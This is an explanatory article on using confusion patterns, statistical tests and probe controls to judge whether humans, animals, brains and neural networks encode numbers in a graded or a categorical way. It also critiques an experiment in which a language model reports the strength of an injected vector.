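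With three values, chance alone could produce 100% neighbouring errors, so no result can beat the baseline. *Exact tests to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* (2017) explains why by showing that the two models coincide for three categories. Luce's choice model predicts quasi-symmetry whenever similarities are symmetric. With three values, a graded code that makes symmetric errors therefore looks the same as a categorical code in which the middle value is both hard to read and popular as an answer.

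With longer scales, a poor fit is still weak evidence for a particular code. Becker and Agresti (1992) consider it unrealistic to expect that when two raters disagree on an ordered scale, their answers are independent. A more direct test adds to the model a single factor, d, that multiplies the expected count for every pair of neighbours. If d = 1, neighbouring errors are as common as expected from the difficulty of the values and the popularity of the answers, and if d = 3, they are three times as common.

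### Shuffling the wrong answers

A ten-digit matrix has 90 cells off the diagonal, and most of them will be nearly empty unless the system makes hundreds of errors. The usual chi-square test of fit is unreliable with counts this low, but a permutation test still works. The test keeps the true value of each error fixed and shuffles the answers among the errors. It discards any shuffle that turns an error into a correct answer, then computes the adjacent share for each remaining shuffle. The p-value is the fraction of these remaining shuffles with an adjacent share at least as high as the observed one.

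This procedure keeps fixed the number of errors on each value and the number of times each wrong answer occurred. If it discards too many shuffles to be practical, a computer can move from one possible table to the next by small exchanges that leave these totals unchanged. A set of exchanges large enough to reach every such table is called a Markov basis, and *Exact tests to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* describes such sets for tables with a fixed diagonal.

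Shuffling all the answers, including the correct ones, destroys the system's accuracy along with any order in its errors, so it doesn't test the errors alone. System B's off-by-one accuracy would fall from 86% to about 28%, a highly significant difference that comes entirely from its correct answers.

### Weighted kappa and the Mantel test

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance. As *Models for Rater Agreement and Reliability* defines it,

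κ = (pₐ − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

where pₐ is the observed rate of agreement and p_c is the rate expected from the row and column totals. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, the credit falls in proportion to the number of steps, and weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed mean distance between truth and answer to the distance expected by chance.

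Weighted kappa depends on both accuracy and how close the errors are to the correct answer. System B's errors are completely unordered, yet its weighted kappa is 0.80, because its mean distance is 0.66 steps, counting correct answers as zero, against 3.3 expected by chance. System A, whose errors are all adjacent, reaches 0.95. But a third system with unordered errors and 95% accuracy would reach 0.94, so a high value is weak evidence that errors are ordered. Comparing a system's weighted and unweighted kappa is more useful. The unweighted value is about 0.80 for both A and B, but only A's weighted value is clearly higher.

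The Mantel test compares two tables of pairwise relations. Here one table holds the number of confusions for each pair of values, and the other holds the difference between the two values. The researcher computes the correlation between the tables, leaving out the diagonal, then recomputes it many times with the value labels randomly shuffled in one table. If a graded code produced the errors, few of the shuffles should give a correlation as strong as the original.

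Short scales have too few possible orders for this test to work. Reversing an order leaves all the differences unchanged, so three values have only three distinct orders and four values have only twelve. With four values, the p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/12, or 0.083.

The Mantel test also fails to correct for popular values that are next to each other. In the example with 4, 5 and 6, the pure guesser's expected confusions give the strongest possible correlation when the three common values are in the middle of the scale. Only one in 84 random orders puts them there, so the test would return p = 0.012 for a system whose answers don't depend on its input. Dividing each count by its expected value under quasi-independence before running the test removes this effect.

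### Controls for probes

A probe has its own biases, which the statistical tests do not separate from the properties of the network. One control is to shuffle the labels across all training examples and train the same kind of probe again. The new probe can learn only how often each label occurs, so its adjacent share on new examples is a baseline that accounts for both the label frequencies and any tendency of the probe to favour the middle of the scale.

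John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter version in 2019 for probes of grammar in language models. In their control task, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A similar control for quantities randomly relabels the values, so 3 might become 7 and 4 might become 1. If the order is in the representations, the probe's errors should still follow the old order, and the adjacent share under the new labels should fall to about the chance baseline. If it stays high, the probe itself favours neighbouring labels.

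An untrained network with the same architecture controls for order that is already in the input. Unless researchers equalise the amount of ink, a picture of five dots contains more than a picture of four, and random weights can preserve the difference. Most of a probe's errors on the untrained network could therefore be between neighbouring numbers. Only a larger share of such errors in the trained network is evidence that training created the order.

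### The sample is the number of errors

A thousand trials may sound like a large sample, but a system that is 99% accurate makes only ten errors in them, and the adjacent share rests on these ten. Suppose five are adjacent and the baseline is 20%. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least five is

Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.03

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten errors. This is a one-sided test, and the result is fragile. If all ten errors happen to concern digits with two neighbours, the baseline is 22% and p rises to 0.05. If the baseline is 52%, as for the peaked distribution above, five adjacent errors are about what one would expect. The 95% confidence interval for the true adjacent share runs from 19% to 81%.

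Ten errors are hardly enough to support any conclusion on a short scale. With four values and a baseline of 50%, nine of the ten would have to be adjacent to reach p < 0.05, since eight give p = 0.055. With three values, all ten would have to be adjacent, and even that result could arise because the middle value is hard to identify and often given as an answer.

The binomial test also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a network misreads six images, three of them as a neighbouring number, and a researcher shows it each image ten times. If it gives the same answer every time, the count is 30 adjacent errors out of 60, and the binomial test gives p ≈ 0.0000002. But there are only six independent cases, and three adjacent errors out of six give p = 0.10.

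To estimate the uncertainty in the adjacent share, researchers should therefore resample by item and not by trial. This means drawing images at random with replacement, including all of an image's trials each time it is drawn, and recomputing the share. The spread of the share over many such resamples shows how much the result depends on a few particular images. For a language model, questions that use the same numbers with slightly different wording are also trials of one item.

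### A case with four classes: the strength of an injected vector

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, 2025) tested whether a language model can report a quantity inside its own activity. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and built vectors for ten concepts, such as "dust" and "betrayal". They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the model's activity at one of four layers. They told the model that a thought had been injected and asked it to classify the strength as weak (1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 or more).

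The headline accuracy of 70% comes from the best single setting, with layer 18, a coefficient of 9 and one of two ways of building the vector. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was 18.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

In the best setting the coefficient was always 9, so the correct answer was always "moderate". A model that always said "moderate" would have scored 100% there. The 70% therefore shows only how often the model said "moderate", and a 25% baseline is appropriate only if the model had no preference among the four answers. The 70% should instead be compared with how often the model said "moderate" at the same layer when the coefficient was 4 or 16. Hahami and colleagues do not report this.

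Choosing the best of many settings also inflates a result, though probably not enough to explain this one. The design had 24 combinations of layer, coefficient and vector type, with up to 20 runs in each. If each run had an independent 25% chance of success, the best of the 24 would reach 14 out of 20 in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The 20 runs were not independent, however, because they used only ten concepts, each injected in two ways, and the model's answers had no randomness. A preference for "moderate" is a more plausible alternative explanation.

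The low overall rate is also hard to interpret. An answer counted as a success only if another language model judged it both coherent and correct, so garbled answers and denials of having mental states counted as failures. The same kind of scoring gave an overall rate of 24% on a question with two options, where guessing should give 50%, so unusable answers were probably common. If fewer than 73% of the answers about strength were coherent, the accuracy among the coherent ones was above 25%. Part of the rise in success at later layers may also reflect fewer garbled answers.

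The experiment tested only the coefficients 4, 9 and 16, so "strong" was never the correct answer. This changes the chance baselines. A "weak" injection has one neighbouring category among the three wrong answers, a "moderate" one has two and a "very strong" one has one. Evenly spread errors would therefore give an adjacent share of 4/9, or 44%, instead of the usual 50% for four classes. Some simple habits would exceed this:

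| Answering habit | Accuracy | Adjacent share | Off-by-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| Always "moderate" | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always "strong" | 0% | 67% | 67% |

Hahami and colleagues published no confusion matrix, so we can't tell whether the model's errors fell on neighbouring strengths more often than these habits would produce. A table with a row for each coefficient and columns for the four answers and incoherent answers would be enough to check. It would also help to test more coefficients, including some between 10 and 15, and a coefficient of zero to show what the model answers when nothing has been injected.

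A later version of the paper uses designs that are less exposed to such habits. To test whether the model notices an injection at all, it adds a control in which the model answers factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, which fully explained its apparent success at detection. To test whether the model can judge strength, the later version presents two sentences with injections of different strength, and the model must pick the one with the stronger injection. It did so far more often than the 50% expected by chance, but only when the injections were at early layers. In the first version, later layers had given better results.

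This comparison does not depend on what the model understands by "moderate", and a preference for the first or second sentence cancels out if the stronger injection appears equally often in each. With only two answers there are no neighbouring errors to count, but a graded code would still predict a distance effect, in which the model chooses correctly more often when the two strengths are further apart.

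## What have such error patterns shown in human memory and in brains?

Psychologists first measured the distance effect in people comparing digits. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time Required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked people which of two digits was larger. They answered faster when the digits were far apart, such as 1 and 9, than when they were close, such as 4 and 5. In Moyer and Landauer's formula, the response time for a larger number L and a smaller number S is proportional to

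log(L / (L − S))

This gives 0.12 for 1 and 9, and 1.61 for 4 and 5. It also gives 0.69 for 1 and 2 but 2.20 for 8 and 9, which fits a second finding, the size effect, that larger numbers are harder to compare when the distance is the same.

The usual explanation is a mental number line. Each digit evokes a noisy position on an inner scale, and people find it hard to order two positions that overlap. This explanation infers how people represent quantity from their slow or wrong comparisons, much as one can infer it from confusions between numbers.

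### A number line or a network

In *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) accept such a scale for dots but not for written numerals. They propose that people store numerals like words, as separate nodes in a network of associations. The distance effect could then come from links between each number and the labels "small" and "large". If someone compares every pair of digits from 1 to 9 equally often, 9 is larger every time, 8 in 87.5% of cases and 7 in 75%. So 7 and 8 have similar links to "large", while 1 is linked to "small" and 9 to "large". They attribute the size effect separately to small numbers being more common in everyday life, since people process common symbols faster.

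The nodes of such a network could form a perfectly categorical code. If each number activated only its own node (a one-hot code), graded links from the nodes to the answer would still produce a distance effect, but the effect would arise in the readout. Krajcsi and colleagues also consider a version in which activity spreads from each node to its neighbours. The patterns for neighbouring numbers then overlap, so the code is graded over a short range even though its nodes are discrete.

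For familiar digits, the number line and the network make nearly the same predictions. When 18 students compared all pairs of digits from 1 to 9, the best version of the number line explained 88.4% of the variance in average response times, and the best version of the network explained 89.3%. For error rates, the figures were 62.5% and 66.7%.

Krajcsi and colleagues therefore taught people new symbols for 1 to 9, which let them control how often each number appeared. Fourteen people saw all the symbols equally often, while 13 saw small numbers more often, as in everyday life. Both groups showed a distance effect, but only the second showed a size effect, although the number line predicts one in both.

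Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, then separated a number's value from its association with "larger" or "smaller" by leaving a gap in the set. Nineteen people learned symbols for only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. The values 3 and 7 are four apart, but 3 is the larger number in 40% of its comparisons and 7 in 60%, the same 20-point difference as between any other neighbours in the set. The associations explained 79% of the variance in response times, compared with 54% for the values.

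Error rates did not separate the two explanations, each of which accounted for 71% of the variance. The errors fitted the values better in a replication with 32 people, but fitted the associations better in a study with familiar digits. The evidence against the number line therefore comes from response times. People might also have learned the new symbols as a plain ordered list. Krajcsi and Kojouharova reply that in the earlier work such symbols sped up responses to familiar digits of similar value, but this effect was not significant in the experiment with two frequency groups.

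Other evidence also suggests that the distance effect has more than one source. People process a digit more easily if the previous one was close in value. A single number line should produce both this priming effect and the distance effect in comparisons, but Krajcsi and Szűcs (2022), in *Symbolic number comparison and number priming*, found no strong correlation between the two across people.

The contrast with dots is less certain. Both accounts assume that judgements of dots do not depend on how often each number appears or how often it is the larger one. In *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (2026), Krajcsi and Kojouharova point out that nobody had tested this assumption. If it is wrong, sensitivity to these statistics cannot show that people store numerals differently from dots.

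### Neurons tuned to number

Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence of how brains encode number. In monkeys, Roitman and colleagues recorded cells whose activity rose or fell steadily with the number of items, starting within 100 milliseconds of the picture's appearance and regardless of the items' size, density or colour. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, found similar cells in a visual area of the pigeon brain. Despite the word "categorical" in the title, the cells' activity mostly rose or fell with the number from one to five, and a compressed scale described it better than a linear one. In higher areas of bird and monkey brains, researchers have instead found neurons whose tuning curves peak at a preferred number.

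Ditz and Nieder (2020), in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, studied such neurons in two crows. The birds saw one to four dots, remembered the number for a second and had to respond when a later picture showed the same number. The dots appeared either all at once or one after another. The crows were right in 71% to 84% of trials, depending on the bird and the format, and found neighbouring numbers hardest to tell apart.

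Ditz and Nieder recorded 376 neurons in an area that may be the crow's equivalent of the primate prefrontal cortex. While the dots were appearing, largely separate groups of neurons responded to number in the sequential and simultaneous formats. During the delay, however, 37 neurons were tuned to number regardless of format. A linear classifier trained on their firing rates identified the number in 43.1% of sequential trials and 41.9% of simultaneous ones, where chance was 25%. A classifier trained only on sequential trials reached 42.8% on simultaneous ones, and one trained only on simultaneous trials reached 44.5% on sequential ones. The activity patterns for each number were therefore similar in both formats.

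The classifier was also less accurate on trials where the crows made mistakes (37.1%) than on trials they got right (44.8%). This links the stored patterns to behaviour, but only as a correlation.

Most of the classifier's errors fell on neighbouring numbers, but with four values, half would do so even if errors were spread evenly. The steady decline of misclassifications with distance is better evidence, and the tuning curves are better still because they do not depend on a classifier. Ditz and Nieder recorded about three neurons per session, so the classifier's inputs must combine activity from different trials. This removes any fluctuations that the neurons share on a single trial, which can create or prevent errors between neighbouring numbers.

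### Numerals and dots in the human brain

It is less clear whether the brain's patterns for numerals are graded in the same way. Kutter and colleagues (2018) recorded single neurons in the medial temporal lobe of neurosurgical patients and found some tuned to sets of dots and others to numerals, as Cai, Hofstetter and Dumoulin (2023) recount in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*. This separation does not settle the question, because each group of neurons could use a graded or a categorical code.

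Cai and colleagues' scans of seven people suggest some overlap between how the brain responds to dots and to numerals. They first located six areas in each hemisphere where the preferred number of dots changes gradually across the surface of the brain, and then showed the numerals 1 to 7. Only one of the six areas responded to numerals, and in the left hemisphere it was tuned to particular ones. The task may have contributed, because people had to press a button whenever the number rose by one, which requires attention to order. An earlier study that asked people to judge only colour found no evidence that one of the other areas responded to numerals.

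Numerals were also harder to decode than dots in *Multi-method brain imaging reveals impaired representations of number*, where a classifier's accuracy was 63% for dots and 47% for numerals. A weaker signal would lower accuracy whether the code was graded or categorical, so this difference does not imply that the code for numerals is categorical.

### Numbers or response buttons?

A decoder's errors can also come from something else that varies with the number, such as the finger a person is about to move. In *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility by scanning 39 adults in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a clearer signal than the more common 3-tesla kind. The participants saw 2, 4, 6 or 8, either as dots or as a digit. In one task they identified the number by pressing one of four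 buttons, and in the other they pressed one of two buttons to say whether it was below or above 5.

A linear classifier identified the number more often than the 25% expected by chance in seven of the eight regions examined. In the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, a classifier trained on dots also worked on digits, and vice versa.

In the first task, people responded to each number with a different finger. A classifier that detected only planned finger movements would therefore appear to decode numbers. It would also transfer from dots to digits, because four dots and the digit 4 require the same press. If the buttons were in numerical order and adjacent fingers produce similar patterns, it would also confuse neighbouring numbers. As a check on data quality, Wilkey and colleagues used activity in the motor cortex to identify which finger people moved, and they succeeded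 for all but one of the 40 people they recruited.

The second task can help separate number from movement, because 2 and 4 share a button and so do 6 and 8. If the classifier relies on the button, it should mislabel 4 as 2 but not as 6. If it relies on number, and the numbers are evenly spaced on a line, the two errors should be equally common. With data from the left parietal lobe, the classifier labelled 4 as 2 in 25.1% of cases and as 6 in 24.2%, and it labelled 6 as 4 in 23.3% and as 8 in 25.5%. With data from the right parietal lobe, it labelled 4 as 2 in 26.5% of cases and as 6 in 23.5%. None of these differences was statistically significant. In a further model, numerical distance predicted the classifier's labels and a shared button did not, so Wilkey and colleagues concluded that the classifier had detected number.

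This check is weaker than it looks. All three differences lean towards the shared button, and for the right parietal lobe p was 0.067. The distance model also includes correct answers, as errors of distance 0, so any classifier that beats chance will tend to show a distance effect. Suppose a classifier identifies 4 correctly 30% of the time and gives each wrong number 23.3% of the time. Its errors don't depend on distance, but the fitted rate falls by 1.7 percentage points per unit of distance.

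Errors alone would give a cleaner test. Reading 4 as 6 and reading 4 as 8 both change the button, so the two errors should be equally common under a button code, while reading 4 as 6 should be more common under a number code.

Even this comparison could mislead because, as Wilkey and colleagues note, attention may also vary with the number in the second task. The numbers 4 and 6 are close to 5 and therefore harder to judge than 2 and 8. If a brain region registers only the button and the difficulty, its response to 4 will partly match its responses to 2, which has the same button, and 6, which has the same difficulty, but not its response to 8. A classifier will then confuse 4 with 2 and 6, as if the region represented the numbers along a line.

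| What the region registers | 4 is mostly mistaken for | 2 is mostly mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 and 6 | 4 |
| Button | 2 | 4 |
| Button and difficulty | 2 and 6 | 4 and 8 |

The row for 2 would show the difference, but Wilkey and colleagues used only the rows for 4 and 6. They also planned the check after seeing the data, and it does not cover the first task. Their results do not show that buttons or difficulty produced the confusions, but the two together could imitate a graded number code in the rows for 4 and 6.

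### Remembering three-digit numbers

Longer numbers could also be stored digit by digit. When people recall a three-digit number from a story, they tend to get the first digit right more often than the other two. Hinrichs and Novick (1982) and Thompson and Siegler (2010) took this as a sign that memory holds a noisy magnitude. An error of 1 changes the last digit of 376, but it takes an error of at least 24 to change the first.

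Eriksson and Lindskog (2017), in *Encoding of Numerical Information in Memory*, worked out what else a noisy magnitude would imply. In their analogue model, the recalled number is the true number plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In their alternative, people store each digit separately as a label, and when they lose one they guess without regard to the digit they saw. If the true digit is i, the probability of recalling j is

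P(j | i) = qⱼ for j ≠ i

P(i | i) = qᵢ + 1 − q

where qⱼ is the probability of losing the digit and guessing j, and q is the sum of all ten. Wrong digits depend only on their own popularity, as in the quasi-independence model when all true values are equally hard.

They first reanalysed Thompson and Siegler's data from 127 second-graders, who had listened to stories containing 14 three-digit numbers. The children's errors had a standard deviation of 300. With that much noise, the analogue model predicts exact recall in 2Φ(0.5/300) − 1 = 0.13% of cases, but the children were exactly right in 2.65%, about twenty times as often. A logarithmic version of the model predicts at most 0.23%.

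The analogue model also predicts the same average error for every number, but the children's errors shifted downwards as the numbers grew. Guessing produces this shift, because a guess that ignores the true number falls further below a large number than a small one. In the separate-digit model, the average error in the first digit falls by q for each unit increase in the true digit.

Each story had contained three numbers of similar size, which the children could have mixed up. Eriksson and Lindskog therefore gave 1,080 adults a one-page story with only one number in it. Half of the adults read it as a number of baseball caps and the other half as a number of grains of sand. They recalled the number after a filler task of about five minutes.

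| | Children | Adults, baseball caps | Adults, grains of sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall: observed | 2.65% | 37.9% | 46% |
| Exact recall: analogue model | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Change in first-digit error per unit: observed | −0.63 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Change in first-digit error per unit: separate digits | −0.78 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Standard deviation of first-digit errors: observed | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.98 |
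| Standard deviation of first-digit errors: separate digits | 3.23 | 2.61 | 2.20 |

The separate-digit model does not constrain exact recall in the same way, because it takes its error rates from the data.

Exact recall and the downward shift are evidence against this particular analogue model, but a more complex one could explain both. If some people remembered the exact number and others only a rough magnitude, exact answers would be common and the remaining errors large. Eriksson and Lindskog also excluded answers above 999, which left large numbers more room for errors below than above.

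The second digit is harder to explain with a rough magnitude, because noise large enough to change the hundreds should erase all information about the tens. Yet when adults got the first digit wrong, they still got the second right in 38% of cases in both experiments, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Children did so in only 12% of cases, close to chance, so this test does not separate the models of memory for them. Language models doing sums, like the adults, sometimes give answers that are far off in value but keep some of the right digits.

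The advantage of the first digit also depended on whether the story gave the number in digits or words. In the baseball-cap experiment, 75% of those who saw digits recalled the first one correctly and 56% the second. Among those who read the number in words, 54% recalled the first digit correctly and 52% the second. If people stored a noisy magnitude, they should recall the first digit better in both formats. Eriksson and Lindskog suggest that digits draw attention to the first position, whereas words spread attention more evenly.

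Their model also assumes that the digits in each position are unordered, so people who forget a 4 are no more likely to answer 5 than people who forget a 9. In all three data sets, the first-digit errors varied slightly less than predicted and shifted less with the true digit, as they would if wrong digits were somewhat closer to the true one than pure guesses. These differences are within sampling error for the adults but not for the children, where confusing numbers from the same story could also have caused them.

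These results need not conflict with the distance effect in comparisons. Eriksson and Lindskog point out that most studies supporting an analogue code had people compare two numbers, while recall requires no comparison. The graded pattern may appear only when a task requires people to relate numbers to each other.

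## Why would training place discrete symbols in order?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors are random before training. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost equally far apart, so a new model starts with a nearly perfect categorical code, and any order among its numbers has to come from training.

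### Learning an order from adjacent pairs

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, looked for this order in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The items were arbitrary tokens with a hidden order. Each question named two items, and the network had to answer which came first. The network trained only on pairs of adjacent items and was tested on all the other pairs. With 15 items, there are 28 training questions and 182 test questions, counting each pair in both directions. Psychologists call this task transitive inference and have used it with children, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

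The networks had one layer, two attention heads and about 50,000 parameters. They learned the adjacent pairs almost at once and the distant pairs only later. As accuracy on distant pairs rose, the embeddings moved from a random scatter towards a single line. With 15 items, an item's position along the main axis of the embeddings correlated at 0.96 with its true rank. Networks with 10 and 20 items showed the same trends.

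Singh also measured the decision margin, the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The margin grew with the distance between the two items, so there was a distance effect even when every answer was correct. If the items lie on a line, this effect follows because the difference between two items is the sum of the gaps between them.

All these results come from the point in training when accuracy on the distant pairs was highest. Both the accuracy and the line deteriorated afterwards, so 0.96 describes the network at its best rather than a stable end state.

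Other studies give stronger evidence for the distance effect than for items being arranged along a line. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports the effect in a transformer trained on adjacent pairs from a set of seven items, along with higher accuracy on pairs that include the first or last item. But *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes networks that solved the same task in different ways and predicted different behaviour, so training need not produce a single line.

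### Why a line is the cheapest arrangement

Singh explains the line by weight decay, a part of the training procedure that continually shrinks a network's weights. Suppose the network compares items by a score, sᵢ = w · hᵢ, where hᵢ is the embedding of item i and w is a fixed direction of length 1. To answer the training questions with some safety margin γ, it needs

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

for every adjacent pair. Among all the embeddings that satisfy this, weight decay favours those with the smallest total squared length. Each embedding has a part along w and a part at right angles to it, so

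|hᵢ|² = sᵢ² + |off-axis part|²

The off-axis part adds length without changing any score. The arrangement that minimises length therefore has no off-axis part for any item, so all the items lie on one line, in the order the constraints require. This argument fits Singh's observation that networks trained without weight decay never formed the line.

The argument describes only the optimum, however, and Singh acknowledges that it does not cover how the arrangement changes during training. A network that keeps training under the same penalty should stay close to the optimum once it gets there, but Singh's networks moved away again.

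It also assumes that training changes the embeddings while the readout stays fixed. The same behaviour can arise when only the readout changes. Cheng and Lippl's *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) models the items as vectors at right angles to each other, which is a categorical code, and trains only the readout. The readout still learns a rank for each item and answers new pairs by subtracting one rank from the other. Similarly, *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) reports that an ordinary least-squares classifier, with no built-in assumption of order, assigns ordered ranks to the items and shows a distance effect.

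Cheng and Lippl also trained four pretrained language models on rankings of nine sports teams, telling them only which of two adjacent teams would win. The models did better on pairs of teams that were further apart in the ranking, whether training could change all the weights or only the final readout. A distance effect therefore does not show that training has rearranged the stored representations.

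### Are the gaps equal?

The spacing determines which neighbours a network confuses most. Singh proves that the optimal arrangement is evenly spaced, but then argues that the spacing should widen at the ends, because an end item appears in only one constraint and can move outwards with a smaller penalty. The plots show wider gaps at the ends, but the two claims cannot both hold for the same optimisation problem, as an example with four items shows.

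Call the three gaps g₁, g₂ and g₃, and centre the scores on zero, which minimises their squares. The total squared length is then

(3g₁² + 4g₂² + 3g₃² + 4g₁g₂ + 4g₂g₃ + 2g₁g₃) / 4

Every term is positive, so widening any gap raises the total. With a hard margin, each gap only has to be at least 1, so minimizing the total makes each exactly 1. The scores are then −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the total is 5. Widening an end gap to 1.3 raises the total to 5.97, while widening the middle gap to 1.3 raises it to 6.29.

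Singh's networks did not train with a hard margin. They used cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the gap widens, though by less and less. With a penalty of strength λ, the quantity to minimise is

Σ log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) + λ Σ sᵢ²

Now each gap widens until the gain no longer covers the cost. By symmetry the two end gaps have the same width, a. If the middle gap is b, the optimum satisfies

1/(1 + eᵃ) = λ(2a + b)

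1/(1 + eᵇ) = λ(2a + 2b)

The right-hand side is larger in the second equation, so b must be smaller than a. The middle gap is the hardest to keep wide because widening it pushes two items outwards on each side.

| Penalty λ | End gaps | Middle gap | Ends wider by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.35 | 4.07 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 2.54 | 2.25 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 48% |

Cheng and Lippl's exact solution for a squared loss leads to the same conclusion. In their formula for four items, each end gap is (1 + p)/(1 − α) times as wide as the middle one. Here p is the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the network represents each pair as a separate unit, which allows it to memorise pairs. The gaps are equal only if p and α are both zero.

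The stretching accumulates over longer chains, but the correlation between position and rank can stay high. With 15 items placed according to their formula, it is still 0.96 when the outermost gaps are about seven times as wide as the middle ones. Singh's correlation is therefore good evidence of order but weak evidence of even spacing. In a network with this geometry, equal noise should cause most confusions in the middle of the scale.

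### The evidence from a pretrained model

Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model that had not been trained on the comparison task, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The digits' positions on the second axis of variation had a correlation of about 0.81 with their rank, while the first axis mostly separated 0 from the other digits. The correlation for the months was 0.41, and the size words also lay roughly in order. Each set had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the other two, so the model did not seem to have a general axis for order.

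These correlations are based on few items. If the positions of ten digits on three axes were random, the best of the three correlations would reach 0.81 about once in seventy cases, so the result for digits is probably not chance. For twelve months, a single random axis would reach 0.41 in nearly one case in five. Singh attributes this low value to the calendar being a cycle, but it is not evidence for a circle. If the months lay on a perfect circle, the correlation along one axis could be anything from 0 to 0.79, depending on the axis's direction.

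As Singh notes, all these findings are correlational. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some causal evidence in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. They erased the direction that encodes rank in small transformers and in the larger Qwen3-32B, and the models then did worse on orders they had learned in training.

### Which numbers occur together in text

Ordinary text contains few explicit comparisons of digits, so a language model may learn their order in some other way. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. Simple word-embedding methods learn vectors whose inner products approximate

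Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often i and j occur together. For months and historical years, they found that this quantity depends mainly on how far apart the two words are in time and falls roughly exponentially with that separation.

The geometry follows from this one regularity. Suppose two numbers k steps apart have M = e^(−k/σ), and the embeddings reproduce M exactly. The distance between them is then

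√(2 − 2e^(−k/σ))

With σ = 5, the distance between two numbers is 0.60 when they are one step apart, 0.81 at two steps and 1.29 at nine, and it cannot exceed 1.41. The distance grows over short ranges much as it does in a thermometer code, and levels off over long ranges, as with tuning curves. When noise is low, a network with such a code should make most of its errors between neighbouring numbers, even though nobody trained it to compare numbers.

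Karkada and colleagues prove that a cyclic set, such as the months, gives a circle, and a set with two ends, such as years, gives an open curve. Both shapes have smaller, faster waves on top, which they call ripples. For months and years, the predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model. They treat the number line as the same case as years but did not test it.

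The circle of months also remained when all information about which months occur together was deleted. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than "August", and a handful of such words was enough to restore the order. For numbers, this suggests that a model could learn part of the order from the things people count or measure, without seeing two numbers in the same sentence.

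### How often each number occurs

Krajcsi and colleagues attributed the size effect in people to small numbers being more common. Frequency could have a similar effect in networks. In the example with four items, suppose that comparisons of the first and second items, the second and third, and the third and fourth occur in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. With the same average weight per comparison and λ = 0.01, the gaps become 3.02, 2.07 and 1.99. Widening a gap reduces the loss more when its comparison is frequent, so training makes that gap wider. This compresses the scale towards the top, and a researcher could mistake it for a logarithmic one. But frequency only changes the spacing here, and the order still comes from the comparisons.

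If how often two numbers appear together depended only on the difference between them, that would not predict logarithmic compression. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* found a strong logarithmic component in a language model, so either the frequency of individual numbers also matters, or co-occurrence in text depends more on the ratio between numbers than on their difference.

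How often a network sees an order also affects whether it stores it. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 different orderings of the same items, with a cue showing which one applied. When a few orderings dominated, the networks learned them and answered from memory. When all were about equally common, the networks became better at working out new orders from statements in the prompt and worse at remembering familiar ones. The digits have only one usual order, which favours storing it.

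The distance effect depends on whether a model learned the order in training or read it in the prompt. When the order appeared only in the prompt, 15 of 18 language models became less accurate as the distance between items grew, presumably because a longer chain of statements creates more chances for error. With facts learned in training, such as the populations of countries, the models usually became more accurate as the distance grew.

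### When models converge on periodic features

Other training pressures produce repeating patterns rather than a number line. *Convergent Evolution* looks for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, and finds them in every language model and word embedding examined. They even appear in a table of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people like round numbers.

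A repeating pattern does not mean that the model has sorted its numbers by last digit. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes to read the last digit and scored them with Cohen's kappa, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on altered versions of the same text:

| Change to the training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
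| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible to each other | 77.2% |
| No two numbers visible to each other | 45.0% |
| Windows of only two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged between documents | 28.8% |
| Every number redrawn at random by overall frequency | chance |

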